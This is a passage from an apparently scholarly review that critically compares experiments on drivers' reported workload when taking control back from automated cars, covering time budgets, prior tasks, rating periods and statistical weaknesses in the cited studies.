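The single rating has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Teh, Jamson and Carsten (2014) used a similar format in *Temporal fluctuations in driving demand* to measure how workload changed with traffic. Maggi and colleagues also call their ratings "continuous", but drivers gave only one number at the end of each trial, which covered five minutes of arrow searches, a takeover lasting a few seconds and two lane changes.

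An experiment in Delft shows how a rating of a whole drive can miss a difference in one part of it. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) studied changes in steering sensitivity rather than takeovers. In one condition the car changed the setting, and in another the driver changed it by pressing a button. After each drive of almost nine minutes, 24 people rated their effort separately for overtaking, a straight road and a curved road, and filled in one NASA-TLX for the whole drive. They reported more effort on the curved road when they had to change the setting themselves, but the NASA-TLX scores showed no significant difference. The effort question and the NASA-TLX do not measure quite the same thing, so how much of the drive each rating covered may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, effort did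 not differ during overtaking, and including that section in a single rating would dilute a difference that arose in the curves.

### Slower to take over, and firmer on the wheel

The drivers' behaviour differed more clearly than their ratings did:

| Measure | Driver-initiated | System-initiated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-engagement time | 9.51 s | 4.98 s | .049 |
| Steering effort with strong guidance | 146 Nm/s | 100 Nm/s | < .01 |
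| Steering effort with weak or no guidance | 92 Nm/s | 87 Nm/s | .54 |
| Index of small steering corrections | 24.8 | 33.0 | < .01 |
| Time looking at the road ahead, with strong guidance | 74% | 65% | .09 |

Re-engagement time ended when the driver requested control. It started with the recorded message in system-initiated trials and when the driver stopped searching for arrows in driver-initiated trials. The driver-initiated times therefore leave out the time drivers needed to notice that they had finished, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much longer these takeovers took. The slowest 5% of driver-initiated takeovers took more than 33 seconds. The published figures for the spread of system-initiated times are unreliable, because 4.82 seconds appears as the standard deviation in the paper and as the median in the thesis.

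Drivers also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before requesting control when they were starting the takeover themselves. Maggi and colleagues suggest that the drivers were checking the traffic and judging whether they could keep the car on a safe path, and that the higher workload may reflect their commitment to taking over as well as they could.

This fits Hart and Staveland's idea of workload as the burden of reaching a particular level of performance. If the explanation is right, a higher rating is not necessarily a bad sign.

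Maggi and colleagues reject the assumption that drivers must be ready because they have decided to take over. Drivers lose track of the traffic during a long period of automation, and deciding to take over does not restore what they have missed. Starting a takeover could therefore raise the load, because the driver has to catch up with the traffic and also judge when to act, whereas a request sets the timing. Melman and colleagues similarly attribute their own result to the effort drivers spent working out when to change the setting. However, some drivers also went through curves with the wrong setting, which would have made the steering harder in any case.

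Drivers in another Leeds study also hesitated when they had to begin a takeover. Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, had 29 people overtake slow cars on a simulated motorway. When drivers had to take over from a Level 2 system before overtaking, they signalled 7.1 seconds after a slow car moved into their lane, compared with 6.0 seconds when they were already driving manually. They also held their speed and lane position less steadily. Madigan and colleagues think drivers may have needed the extra second to check the system and the traffic. Their questionnaires covered acceptance and usability, not workload, so the study cannot show whether the delay came with a higher workload.

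The higher workload ratings may have come from a struggle over the wheel rather than from starting the takeover. In the steering data from the 2020 experiment, drivers who had started the takeover steered harder only when the car was guiding the wheel strongly, which probably means they were working against it. Drivers who had answered a request tended to let the car steer. Half of the handover designs had strong guidance, so this struggle could have raised the average ratings. Maggi and colleagues could check this by comparing the ratings with and without strong guidance, but they report only the overall averages.

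One measure even showed the opposite pattern. Frequent small steering corrections, which earlier researchers had associated with higher task demand, were more common after system-initiated takeovers. Maggi and colleagues attribute them to the automation, which had to compensate when drivers were barely steering. If so, the corrections don't indicate how hard the drivers were working.

### Drivers did not choose when to take over

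Drivers in the driver-initiated trials were instructed to take over after 280 searches, rather than when they wanted to drive or judged that the traffic required it. Part of the extra workload may therefore come from keeping count, which a driver in a real car would not have to do. Many drivers found this difficult. Maggi reports that they often went past 280 before they noticed, because the task was so monotonous.

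The count may also have made the driver-initiated trials longer. Maggi chose 280 after pilot tests so that nobody would reach it in under five minutes, whereas the recorded request came after five minutes. People who searched slowly or went past the count would have done more searches before giving their rating, which could have made the trial seem more demanding regardless of who started the takeover.

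Maggi calls the count an "artifice" and says that letting drivers take over whenever they wanted would have been ideal. He decided against it because their behaviour would have varied too much for a fair comparison with the requested takeovers. Even with the count, he left the driver-initiated trials out of a later analysis of the same experiment because drivers had taken much longer over them. This difference in time is equally a concern for the workload comparison.

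The recorded request was also unusually easy to handle. It came at the same point in each system-initiated trial, when nothing on the road was urgent, and drivers had no time limit for responding. A sudden request with little time to respond could well be more demanding than starting a takeover oneself. Melman and colleagues cite research in which people reported more workload when a machine changed its own mode than when they changed it themselves, because they found the machine's reasons for switching confusing.

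### The second experiment found no difference

For the thesis, Maggi ran another experiment with 18 drivers in a more realistic simulator, a car body inside a dome with a 300-degree view. They again drove 12 trials and took over either after a recorded request or after a set number of arrow searches. The automated driving lasted only two minutes. After taking over, drivers steered for 10 seconds with guidance that switched on and off, and they did not have to change lanes. They rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every trial but did not complete the NASA-TLX.

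Neither the kind of takeover nor the steering guidance had a significant effect on reported workload, which averaged 3.61. Re-engagement time averaged 5.94 seconds and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of takeover. Maggi thinks the more realistic simulator may have led drivers to take the wheel promptly regardless of who started the takeover.

Drivers who started the takeover still steered more firmly. Between 3 and 4.5 seconds after the handover, their average steering effort was 55 Nm/s, compared with 33 Nm/s for drivers who had answered a request, who began to steer actively only after about five seconds.

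In this experiment, firmer steering came without a significant rise in reported workload, which is some evidence against the idea that commitment to steering raises it. If the difference in the 2020 experiment was real, it may have come more from the long hesitation before the takeover, which was absent this time. The rating was also better suited to detecting an effect of the takeover than in 2020, because it covered about two minutes instead of seven and no crash could distort it.

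However, Maggi reports only the overall workload average, so the size and direction of any difference between the two kinds of takeover are unknown. If the true difference were 0.38 points and the ratings were as variable as before, the difference would be statistically significant in only slightly more than half of experiments with 18 drivers.

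## The Southampton experiment on takeovers without time pressure

In the Toronto experiment, every takeover request came with an obstacle that the driver had to avoid at once. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied requests without this urgency. At the University of Southampton, 26 drivers resumed control of a simulated car at their own pace after it prompted them. They reported much more time pressure if they had been reading than if they had been watching the road, although they had no deadline in either case. Eriksson and Stanton write that the scores "implied optimal workload", but the experiment gives no standard for an optimal score.

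### A request but no deadline

Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the experiment in detail. Drivers aged 20 to 52 sat in a stationary Jaguar and travelled 30 km along a simulated three-lane motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h), which takes about 16 minutes. They monitored the system in one automated drive and read in another, and they also completed a manual drive. The article mentions a newspaper, but according to the thesis they read an issue of *National Geographic*.

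During the automated drives, a computer-generated voice and an icon instructed drivers every 30 to 45 seconds either to resume control or to hand it back to the automation. Each drive was long enough for about 12 takeovers, and drivers must have driven manually for roughly half of it. They switched modes by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console. They were to follow the instructions only when they felt safe doing so, and the automation kept driving until they responded.

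The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds after monitoring and 6.06 seconds after reading. In the earlier experiments that Eriksson reviewed, most of them with urgent requests, the median was 2.47 seconds. Takeover times in the monitoring drive ranged from 2 seconds to nearly 26. Eriksson suggests that readers took longer partly because they had to put the magazine down and partly because they were giving themselves time to switch tasks.

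These takeovers fall between the usual mandatory and discretionary cases. The system started them and drivers were supposed to comply, but nothing on the road required them to. A real-world equivalent would be a car asking the driver to take over well before a motorway exit. Eriksson expects such requests to be more common than emergencies, because a car can often foresee where its automation will reach its limits.

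We cannot tell from Eriksson and Stanton's ratings whether mandatory takeovers are demanding because they are urgent or because drivers dislike being told to take over. The experiment included neither urgent requests nor takeovers that drivers chose for themselves. Without these comparisons, we cannot tell whether removing the time pressure made the requested takeovers easier, as the first explanation predicts, or left them demanding, as the second predicts. The Leeds experiment varied who started the takeover without imposing a deadline, and the requested takeovers received slightly lower workload scores. The Southampton ratings are still useful because Eriksson reports all six NASA-TLX subscales.

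### Time pressure without a deadline

Drivers filled in the raw TLX at the end of each drive. The median scores were:

| Rating | Monitoring | Reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 7.5 | 10.5 | .16 |
| Physical demand | 4 | 5.5 | .054 |
| Temporal demand | 3 | 8.5 | .002 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 6 | 4.5 | .63 |
| Effort | 5 | 7 | .82 |
| Frustration | 4 | 6.5 | .30 |
| Overall | 5 | 6.2 | .051 |

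The thesis prints the p-value for temporal demand only as 0.00, so the value given in this report is calculated from the test statistic. Eriksson does not state the range of the scale he used, but he later used a form with 21 marks. If he used the same form in this experiment, each mark is worth 5 points on a 0–100 scale. In that case, reading raised median temporal demand by about 27 points and the overall median by about 6.

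The difference in temporal demand is large and remains significant after correction for the seven comparisons. Eriksson suggests that drivers who were reading may have been unsure how long the car could manage before it forced them to take over, which it never did. He had also reminded them that they were responsible for safety in either mode. He also suggests that the pace of the experiment may have contributed, since drivers had to pick up the magazine or put it down every 30 to 45 seconds. This seems the more likely cause, because the questionnaire's temporal demand item covers the pace of events, and such frequent interruptions would feel hurried even if drivers could take their time responding to each one.

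A later experiment in the thesis, published separately as *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019), supports this interpretation. In it, 25 people played the video game *Angry Birds* in an automated car, which asked them to take over when it was 12 seconds from colliding with a slow vehicle. When the only warning was a vibrating seat, the players rated temporal demand 8.9 on average, close to the readers' median of 8.5. The players had a deadline, but they got a request only about every two minutes. The match may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different simulators and an average is not a median. Still, a high temporal demand score does not necessarily mean that drivers had little time to take over.

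The overall difference in workload between reading and monitoring just missed statistical significance, which is not evidence that the workload was the same. In Toronto, a non-driving task added about 12 points to the workload of discretionary takeovers and apparently almost nothing to that of mandatory ones. If urgency hides the effect of the earlier activity, requested takeovers without urgency should resemble discretionary ones. The 6-point difference in Southampton is halfway between the two Toronto results and too uncertain to support either.

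### The same requests on a real motorway

Eriksson repeated the monitoring condition on the M40 and M42 motorways in England with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the drivers were still responsible for watching the road. An experimenter in the back seat triggered the requests, which were shown on an iPad beside the instrument panel, and a safety driver sat in front. The drivers took over in a median of 3.08 seconds, about 1.5 seconds faster than in the simulator. Eriksson thinks the real risk was the main reason, though the drivers on the road also had a control stalk instead of a touchscreen and more experience with driver assistance.

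The median overall workload was 4.75 on the road and 5.16 in the simulator, and none of the subscales differed significantly. Eriksson counts this as support for using simulators to study takeovers. However, he compared 12 people with a different 26, and scores varied so widely within both groups that the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. He also found no correlations between the scores of on-road drivers and simulator drivers of similar age and the same gender, which is unsurprising because two strangers have little reason to give matching ratings.

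Eriksson says that drivers in the motorway study completed the NASA-TLX "with respect to the control transition process". He does not mention this instruction when describing the original simulator study. If drivers in that study rated only the transitions, their scores combine about 12 takeovers with 12 handovers to the automation. If they rated the whole drive, the scores also include several minutes of monitoring or reading and about as much manual driving. The temporal demand score of 3 while monitoring could therefore mean that the takeovers felt unhurried, or that most of the drive did.

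### What would make a score optimal?

In the thesis, Eriksson calls the workload optimal because he places the overall medians of 5 and 6.2 "approximately at the halfway point on the scale". They would be near halfway on a scale from 0 to 10, but the median for mental demand in the reading drive was 10.5, so the scale must go higher. On the 21-mark form, 5 and 6.2 are between a fifth and a third of the way up. When Eriksson later compares the monitoring drive with the motorway study, he says that the medians in both imply "relatively low workload", although he had earlier called the same simulator ratings optimal.

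Even a score at the midpoint would not show that the workload was optimal, because the middle of each rating line has no special meaning. A middling overall score can also come from extreme ratings. A driver who rates mental demand, temporal demand and effort at 100 and the other three subscales at 0 is probably overloaded, but gets the same raw score of 50 as a driver who marks 50 on every line.

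The median also does not show how much the drivers differed. In the monitoring drive, the middle half of the overall scores spanned 7.33 marks, more than a third of the scale. Eriksson makes a similar point about takeover times, warning manufacturers against designing for the median driver because that leaves out everyone who needs longer. By the same reasoning, a median workload score cannot show that the load suited most drivers.

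The idea of an optimal workload, a level at which people drive best, is reasonable in itself. Too much load leaves a driver unable to keep up, and too little may also be harmful. Eriksson cites a theory by Young and Stanton that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, so they cope badly when demand suddenly rises. To find the optimum, an experimenter would have to vary the demand in several steps and record the workload rating and driving performance at each one. The rating that went with the best driving would be the optimum for that task, and another task could have a different one.

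Eriksson cites Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland (2011), *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, for the claim about optimal loading. They tested displays for a cruise control system that can bring the car to a complete stop. With a radar display, drivers correctly identified more of the changes that the system had detected, but they also reported a higher workload.

The experiment with *Angry Birds* suggests the opposite. In some drives, the display also showed whether the next lane was free, or used an arrow to tell drivers to brake or change lanes. When traffic blocked the next lane, drivers correctly waited for it to pass in 76% of cases with only the vibrating seat and in 84% when they also saw the arrow. Average workload was 7.43 with the seat alone and 6.43 with the arrow. Workload differed across the four displays overall (p = .013), but no two differed significantly after correction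 for multiple comparisons. The thesis also gives a total score of 4.46 for the display that marked the lane as free or blocked, but this must be an error, because that display's six subscales average 6.47.

In both studies the display probably affected workload and performance separately, so neither shows that a particular level of workload improves driving. But the two results make it hard to defend one optimal score for all driving tasks, let alone one at the midpoint.

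### The missing comparisons

A more modest standard would be the same person's rating of manual driving. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers also drove manually and were supposed to fill in the questionnaire after every drive, but the thesis gives workload scores only for the two automated drives. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues included manual driving in two simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, so they could report that automation lowered physical demand and effort. Such a comparison would show whether being asked to take over every minute or so is harder than driving manually, though it could not identify an optimum either.

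Eriksson compared steering after a takeover with that in the manual drive. For the first 20 seconds after taking control, drivers kept their position in the lane about as well as in manual driving, but their steering angle varied much more. This was true after both monitoring and reading. Eriksson interprets the extra steering as effort, but also suggests that drivers may have been testing how the car responded. If it was effort, drivers might have rated effort higher for the automated drives than for the manual one, which scores from the manual drive could have tested.

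Eriksson also credits the lack of a deadline with keeping workload at a good level. He argues that drivers regulated their own load by taking longer when they had been reading. The longer takeover times fit this, but drivers who had been reading also needed time to put down the magazine, and they still reported more time pressure. Later in the thesis, he writes that the experiments showed self-paced takeovers to be better for workload than system-paced ones, but none of those experiments included system-paced takeovers. He compares the driving, but not the workload, with published results from urgent takeovers. To test the claim, the same drivers would have to respond to the same request equally often with and without a deadline, and rate each kind of takeover separately.

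## Experiments on time budgets and on what the driver was doing beforehand

The Southampton drivers could take as long as they liked to take over, but in most experiments on mandatory takeovers the car sets a deadline. Several research groups have varied this deadline, the hazard ahead or the task that the request interrupts, and collected NASA-TLX ratings. Shorter deadlines raised reported workload only slightly. The interrupted task usually affected the ratings more, but they may reflect the workload of that task as much as that of the takeover.

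### Time budgets from 3 to 12 seconds

*Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in Wuhan in which 37 people aged 22 to 29 each took over a simulated car 16 times. The takeovers covered every combination of two time budgets (3 and 7 seconds), two reasons for the request (an accident ahead or disappearing lane markings) and four activities beforehand. Each trial began with two minutes of automated driving. After the takeover, participants drove manually for a while, parked in the emergency lane and filled in the NASA-TLX. They rated each subscale from 1 to 10 and ranked the subscales by importance to determine their weights.

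The average weighted score was 4.00 with the 3-second budget and 3.71 with the 7-second budget, a difference of about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference was just significant in a rank correlation (p = .049) and just short of significance in a comparison of two groups (p = .051). Both tests treat the ratings as if they came from different people, so comparing each driver's ratings under the two budgets would probably have given a clearer answer.

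Some of the data also seem to be missing. Zhang and colleagues collected 560 valid forms, so the average rank across both groups should be 280.5, but the groups have average ranks of 267 and 241. The published statistics fit about 507 forms, and the paper does not explain the difference. The order of the trials is less of a worry. The paper lists a single sequence of 16 trials, apparently the same for everyone, in which each time budget, reason and activity has an average position of 8.5, so steady practice or fatigue should not have favoured any of them.

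In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested longer time budgets as part of their work on warnings that adapt to the driver. In a simulator in Saarbrücken, 37 drivers saw a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds, after which the car would stop driving itself, with no hazard ahead. Drivers gave their NASA-TLX ratings aloud after each takeover. Of the six subscales, only temporal demand differed reliably with the time budget, and only between the 4-second and 12-second countdowns. The confidence interval for that difference ran from 0.07 to 1.61 rating points, so the difference may have been tiny. The visible countdown may also have made drivers more aware of the deadline.

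The drivers left most of the extra time unused. On average, they had 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left when they took control, so they responded after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the budget delayed the takeover by only about one second, which may be why most of the ratings hardly changed.

Neither experiment compared an urgent takeover with an unhurried one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) classifies a takeover as highly urgent if a collision is at most 8 seconds away, and as low urgency if a collision is at least 15 seconds away or there is no foreseeable risk of one. By this standard, takeovers with either Wuhan budget were highly urgent when an accident blocked the road, while those with any of the three Saarbrücken budgets were arguably low urgency. The small effects of time budget on workload therefore do not show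 that urgency is unimportant.

The physiological measures did not support the ratings. Gomaa and colleagues estimated workload from brain activity recorded at the scalp (EEG) and found no effect of time budget, which they attribute to drivers' movements disturbing the signal. In Wuhan, drivers' pupils were wider with the 7-second budget, which would usually indicate higher load, the opposite of what the ratings showed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with more time took in more of their surroundings. However, in the trials with disappearing lane markings, pupils were already wider in the 7-second condition before the request, when drivers could not have known how long they would have. Something else, such as the brightness of the simulated scene, probably contributed.

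### Hazards, city streets and warning displays

The reason for the request had a somewhat larger effect in Wuhan than the time budget did. Scores averaged 4.08 when there was an accident ahead and 3.63 when the lane markings disappeared (p = .002), a difference of about 5 points on a 0–100 scale. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the difference between a takeover drivers consider necessary and one they do not. That is close to the distinction between mandatory and discretionary takeovers, except that the car requested both takeovers. But the accident also forced drivers to steer around an obstacle, as in the Toronto experiment, so the extra load may have come from the manoeuvre.

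City driving seems to add to the load as well. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 drivers in Xi'an take over on simulated motorways and urban roads. The drivers reported higher workload on the urban roads, but the paper shows the average ratings only in a chart, without a significance test. Takeovers also took about 0.7 standard deviations longer there. With valid data from only 12 drivers, that difference would just reach significance. In the larger Saarbrücken experiment, drivers also rated mental, physical and temporal demand and effort higher in the city than in the countryside, although the speed limit was 70 km/h in both.

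In a second Saarbrücken experiment, Gomaa and colleagues showed 29 drivers a takeover request 7 seconds before a collision, either on a head-up display in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but with the head-up display drivers rated physical demand, temporal demand and frustration about 0.7 to 0.9 points lower each, and performance 0.9 points higher. The paper defines higher ratings as more strain on all six subscales, but treats the higher performance rating as an improvement. If the researchers did not reverse that subscale when calculating the total, better performance would have raised the workload score and offset some of the reduction in the other three.

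Drivers may have reported less frustration with the head-up display mainly because they missed fewer takeover requests. They missed 3 with the head-up display and 15 with the tablet, and after each missed request the car braked to a halt by itself. That could frustrate a driver even though no takeover occurred.

### Reading, texting and watching the road

In Wuhan, the workload score depended most on what drivers had been doing before the request. It averaged 4.39 after a task of finding mistakes, 4.02 after chatting, 3.87 after texting and about 3.07 after only monitoring the road. Scores did not differ significantly among the three tasks, but all were higher than the score for monitoring. Finding mistakes raised the score by about 15 points on a 0–100 scale compared with monitoring, roughly five times the effect of the time budget.

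In Toronto, a non-driving task apparently did not increase workload in mandatory takeovers, perhaps because the emergency dominated the ratings. The Wuhan results do not support that explanation. The difference in workload between finding mistakes and monitoring was 1.32 points both with an accident ahead and with missing lane markings. If urgency masked the effect of the task, the difference should have been smaller with the 3-second budget than with the 7-second one, but it was slightly larger (1.47 versus 1.21).

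An earlier experiment in Darmstadt compared the tasks without a takeover to rate. For *Effects of non-driving related tasks on mental workload and take-over times*, Müller, Fernandes-Estrela and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 56 people aged 19 to 59 who did five activities in a car that drove itself through a simulated city. Each activity had a drive of about 19 minutes in three parts. The researchers first recorded heart activity for seven minutes, after which participants completed the weighted NASA-TLX. In the second part, they continued the activity while pressing a button whenever a small light came on near the left eye, which is a detection-response task. The takeover request came only in the third part, with a time budget of 6 seconds. The averages were:

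| Activity | NASA-TLX (0–100) | Response to light | Heart-rate variability | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 52.5 | 455 ms | 39.1 ms | 1.64 s |
| Listening to a radio report | 50.8 | 347 ms | 39.1 ms | 1.10 s |
| Watching a video | 48.6 | 362 ms | 39.9 ms | 1.48 s |
| Texting | 45.7 | 537 ms | 33.6 ms | 1.49 s |
| Monitoring the drive | 42.2 | 336 ms | 39.2 ms | 1.11 s |
| Sitting in the paused simulator | 23.2 | 268 ms | 46.3 ms | – |

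Lower heart-rate variability and slower responses to the light both suggest higher load. On the NASA-TLX, all five activities scored well above sitting in the paused simulator, but the only significant difference among the five was between reading and monitoring. The detection-response task distinguished the activities much better and gave a different ranking. Texting had the second-lowest workload rating but produced the slowest responses. Listening had the second-highest rating, yet people who had been listening responded to the light almost as quickly as those who had only been monitoring, and took over just as fast.

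Müller and colleagues think enjoyment lowered the score for texting. Participants chatted with the experimenter about topics such as favourite foods and holidays, and rated their frustration low. A reward may have raised the ratings for some other activities. Participants earned extra money for correctly answering at least half of the questions about the content, and they probably had more to memorize from a radio report than from a chat.

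The detection-response task and the heart data do not prove that texting was more mentally demanding than its NASA-TLX score suggests. The response button was on the door's armrest, so people who were texting may have responded slowly because their hands were busy. Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that typing itself can lower heart-rate variability.

The Wuhan pupil data have a similar problem. Pupils were widest with chatting, second widest with monitoring, and narrower with texting and finding mistakes, even though monitoring had the lowest workload rating. Chatting and monitoring left drivers free to look at the road, so pupil width may partly reflect what drivers were looking at.

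In Xi'an, the ratings and the heart data agreed better. Drivers generally rated their workload lowest when listening to music, higher when watching videos, and highest when reading news and summarizing it aloud. The heart measures also indicated the most strain with the news task. But on urban roads, drivers took longest to take over after watching videos, although they had rated the news task as more demanding.

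### Lower ratings after a memory task

In July 2026, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, reported the opposite effect of a task. At Villanova University in Pennsylvania, 38 drivers took over because a pedestrian had entered the road or because a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Beforehand they had no task, held a conversation or did an N-back task, in which they listened to a series of items and compared each one with the item two places earlier. Every driver met all six combinations and filled in the NASA-TLX after each. The published model coefficients give these averages, apparently on a ten-point scale and from 31 of the drivers. The first number in each cell is for the pedestrian and the second for the crash:

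| Subscale | No task | Conversation | N-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 1.9 |
| Physical demand | 1.7 / 1.8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.7 / 1.2 |
| Temporal demand | 3.6 / 3.6 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 2.0 |
| Performance (higher is better) | 6.1 / 5.6 | 7.2 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| Effort | 3.5 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 2.2 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Frustration | 3.0 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 1.9 / 1.1 |

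Drivers reported less mental demand, effort and frustration after the N-back task than after no task, and thought they had performed better. Azimi and colleagues highlight the differences for the pedestrian, such as 1.3 points for mental demand, but the difference in mental demand was larger for the crash, at 2.4 points.

On the form, drivers rated "the preceding scenario", which they could have taken to mean the takeover alone or the whole drive, including the memory task. If they rated the whole drive, the result is strange, because a demanding memory task should have raised their mental demand scores.

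This pattern makes more sense if the drivers rated only the takeover. Steering around a stopped car may feel easy to someone who has just been working to remember a series of items, and harder to someone who has been sitting idle. Such a contrast effect would fit the ratings, which were mostly lowest after the N-back and intermediate after a conversation. The Wuhan drivers may have given higher ratings after a task because they included the task in what they rated. Neither paper reports how drivers understood the question, so this explanation is a guess.

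Azimi and colleagues suggest two explanations and do not discuss contrast. The first is that waiting for a possible emergency with nothing else to do is demanding, and that the N-back memory task and the conversation gave drivers something to focus on. The Darmstadt and Wuhan results count against this, since monitoring had the lowest ratings in both. The second is that drivers neglected the assigned task and watched the road instead. That could explain why the task did not raise workload ratings, but it hardly explains why ratings were lower than those of drivers who only watched the road. The paper reports no scores for the N-back task, which would have shown whether drivers kept doing it.

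They also cite physiological measures as evidence that the load really was lower. Before the pedestrian appeared, drivers had about 2.0 skin-conductance responses (brief rises in sweating that indicate arousal) with the N-back task, compared with 4.9 without a task. But the rates per minute did not differ significantly, at 2.7 with the task and 3.3 without. Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that the recordings lasted about 45 seconds with the task and 90 seconds without. The drives without a task may therefore have involved more waiting, which could also have affected the workload ratings.

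Only two of the four task conditions showed lower blood oxygen in the front of the brain than the no-task pedestrian drives. Azimi and colleagues suggest in their results that competing demands prevented the brain from supplying more oxygen, which would mean the load was high, but in their discussion they treat the drop as evidence that the load was low.

The type of hazard clearly affected the driving but not the ratings. Without a task, drivers needed about 15 seconds from their first action to get clear of the pedestrian and less than 9 seconds for the crashed vehicle, and they braked harder for the pedestrian. None of the six subscales showed a significant effect of hazard type, but the coefficients that Azimi and colleagues cite compare the hazards only in the drives without a task. Averaged over all three conditions, frustration was about 0.6 points lower for the crash, with a standard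 error of about 0.22. That difference would be significant if frustration were the only subscale tested. The pedestrian always came before the crash, so drivers may simply have become more comfortable by then.

### Load before the takeover and load during it

The questionnaires in these experiments cover different periods:

| Experiment | When drivers gave their ratings | What the score can include |
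|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | After seven minutes of the activity, before any request in that drive | The activity in the automated car |
| Zhang and colleagues | After parking, following each takeover | The activity, the takeover and manual driving |
| Gomaa and colleagues (both experiments) | After each takeover, once the car was driving itself again | The takeover and manual driving, and perhaps the earlier task |
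| Liu and colleagues | After the trials | The task and the takeover |
| Azimi and colleagues | After stopping, following each takeover | The takeover, and perhaps the earlier task |

Only the Darmstadt scores clearly cover a single period, the time before the takeover. They therefore cannot show that reading makes a takeover feel more demanding, even though people who had been reading took longer to respond. The Wuhan scores cannot show this either. In Darmstadt, reading raised the pre-takeover score by 10 points compared with monitoring, so the 15-point effect of finding mistakes in Wuhan could also have come entirely from the two minutes that drivers spent on the task.

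The effects of time budget are easier to interpret because drivers could not know their deadline until the takeover request came. Any real effect on workload must therefore have arisen from then on. But if the rating also covered two minutes of texting and a stretch of manual driving, a 3-point difference could reflect a much larger difference during the takeover.

The distinction between the two periods also matters when applying the idea of an optimal workload, which Eriksson used to interpret the Southampton scores. If the idea applies to load during automated driving, takeover performance would be best at a moderate load and worse above or below it. Müller and colleagues warn against too little load as well as too much, because having too little to do can make drivers tired.

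Azimi and colleagues' own data show harm only from too much load. Drivers who responded more slowly to the light in the detection-response task tended to take over more slowly, but this explained only 10% of the variation in takeover time. The monitoring drives had the lowest load on both the questionnaire and the detection-response task, yet their average takeover time was among the shortest. A 19-minute drive may be too short for boredom to have an effect, particularly in a city, and a fast response does not guarantee a good manoeuvre. The study also found no significant difference in how long drivers took to get clear of the hazard with and without a task. The questionnaire could not test the upside-down U because drivers completed it after the takeover, whose difficulty could have influenced their ratings.

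Liang and colleagues describe another upside-down U, between the time budget and the outcome of the takeover. They reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time a driver needs, but get worse if it is unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This relationship does not show how workload affects takeovers, because a driver with a long budget could have been either bored or overloaded when the request came.

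An experimenter could have drivers rate only the automated stretch in some drives, which would end without a takeover request, and only the takeover in others. If contrast explains the Villanova result, drivers should rate the stretch with the N-back task as demanding and the takeover after it as easy. If waiting with nothing to do is the burden, drivers should rate the stretch without a task as more demanding than the stretch with one, before any hazard appears.

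## Whether load adds up over repeated takeovers

Drivers in Toronto reported more load in drives with more discretionary takeovers, and Ansar and Farooq suggest that repeated takeovers may place a "cumulative cognitive burden" on drivers. Their data cannot show this, because drivers chose how often to take over and rated each drive once, not each takeover. Most of the other evidence on repetition suggests the opposite. One driver who took over 64 times found the requests less demanding with practice, and people who used an automated car on six different days reported less stress after the first day.

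Load can add up in two senses. A drive with three takeovers gives the driver more to do than a drive with one, so it may deserve a higher rating even if the third takeover is no harder than the first. "Cumulative burden" suggests a stronger sense, in which earlier takeovers make a later one harder than it would have been on its own. Only in this sense would the first four takeovers of a journey make a driver cope worse with the fifth.

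### How large the Toronto effect is

In the regression for discretionary takeovers, the normalized TLX score rose by 0.063 with each successive takeover (t = 2.79). If Ansar and Farooq normalized the scores by dividing them by 100, this is about 6 points on a 0–100 scale. If they instead rescaled them so that the lowest observed score became 0 and the highest became 1, the rise would be smaller. With observed scores from 10 to 85, for example, it would be 0.063 × 75, or just under 5 points. They don't state which method they used, so the estimated rise is at most about 6 points. If they divided by 100, the t-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 11 points.

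The size of the increase also depends on how Ansar and Farooq coded the takeover number. They interpret the coefficient as the rise for each further takeover, which is correct if they coded the takeovers as 1, 2 and 3. The third would then score about 13 points above the first. But they also write that their models contain normalized continuous variables and yes-or-no variables. If they rescaled the takeover number to run from 0 to 1, or recorded only whether a takeover was the first, the whole difference between the first takeover and the last is 6 points.

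The regression for mandatory takeovers has no term for takeover number. Ansar and Farooq list only first takeovers in that condition, so they could not test whether repeated mandatory takeovers affect load. The regression on all takeovers gives a coefficient of 0.06 for takeover number (t = 2.44), nearly the same as in the discretionary regression. But every second or later takeover in it is discretionary, so it mostly repeats the discretionary result.

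Drivers in the mandatory condition took over repeatedly during their visit, once per drive. None of the three regressions includes a term for a drive's position in the session (first to fourth), which could have tested whether load built up over the half hour for both types of takeover.

### One rating for the whole drive

Of the 109 drives with a discretionary takeover, 72 had only one and 37 had more. Drivers gave one score per drive, even if they took over three times, so the scores cannot show whether workload rose from one takeover to the next. The coefficient must therefore come from differences between drives.

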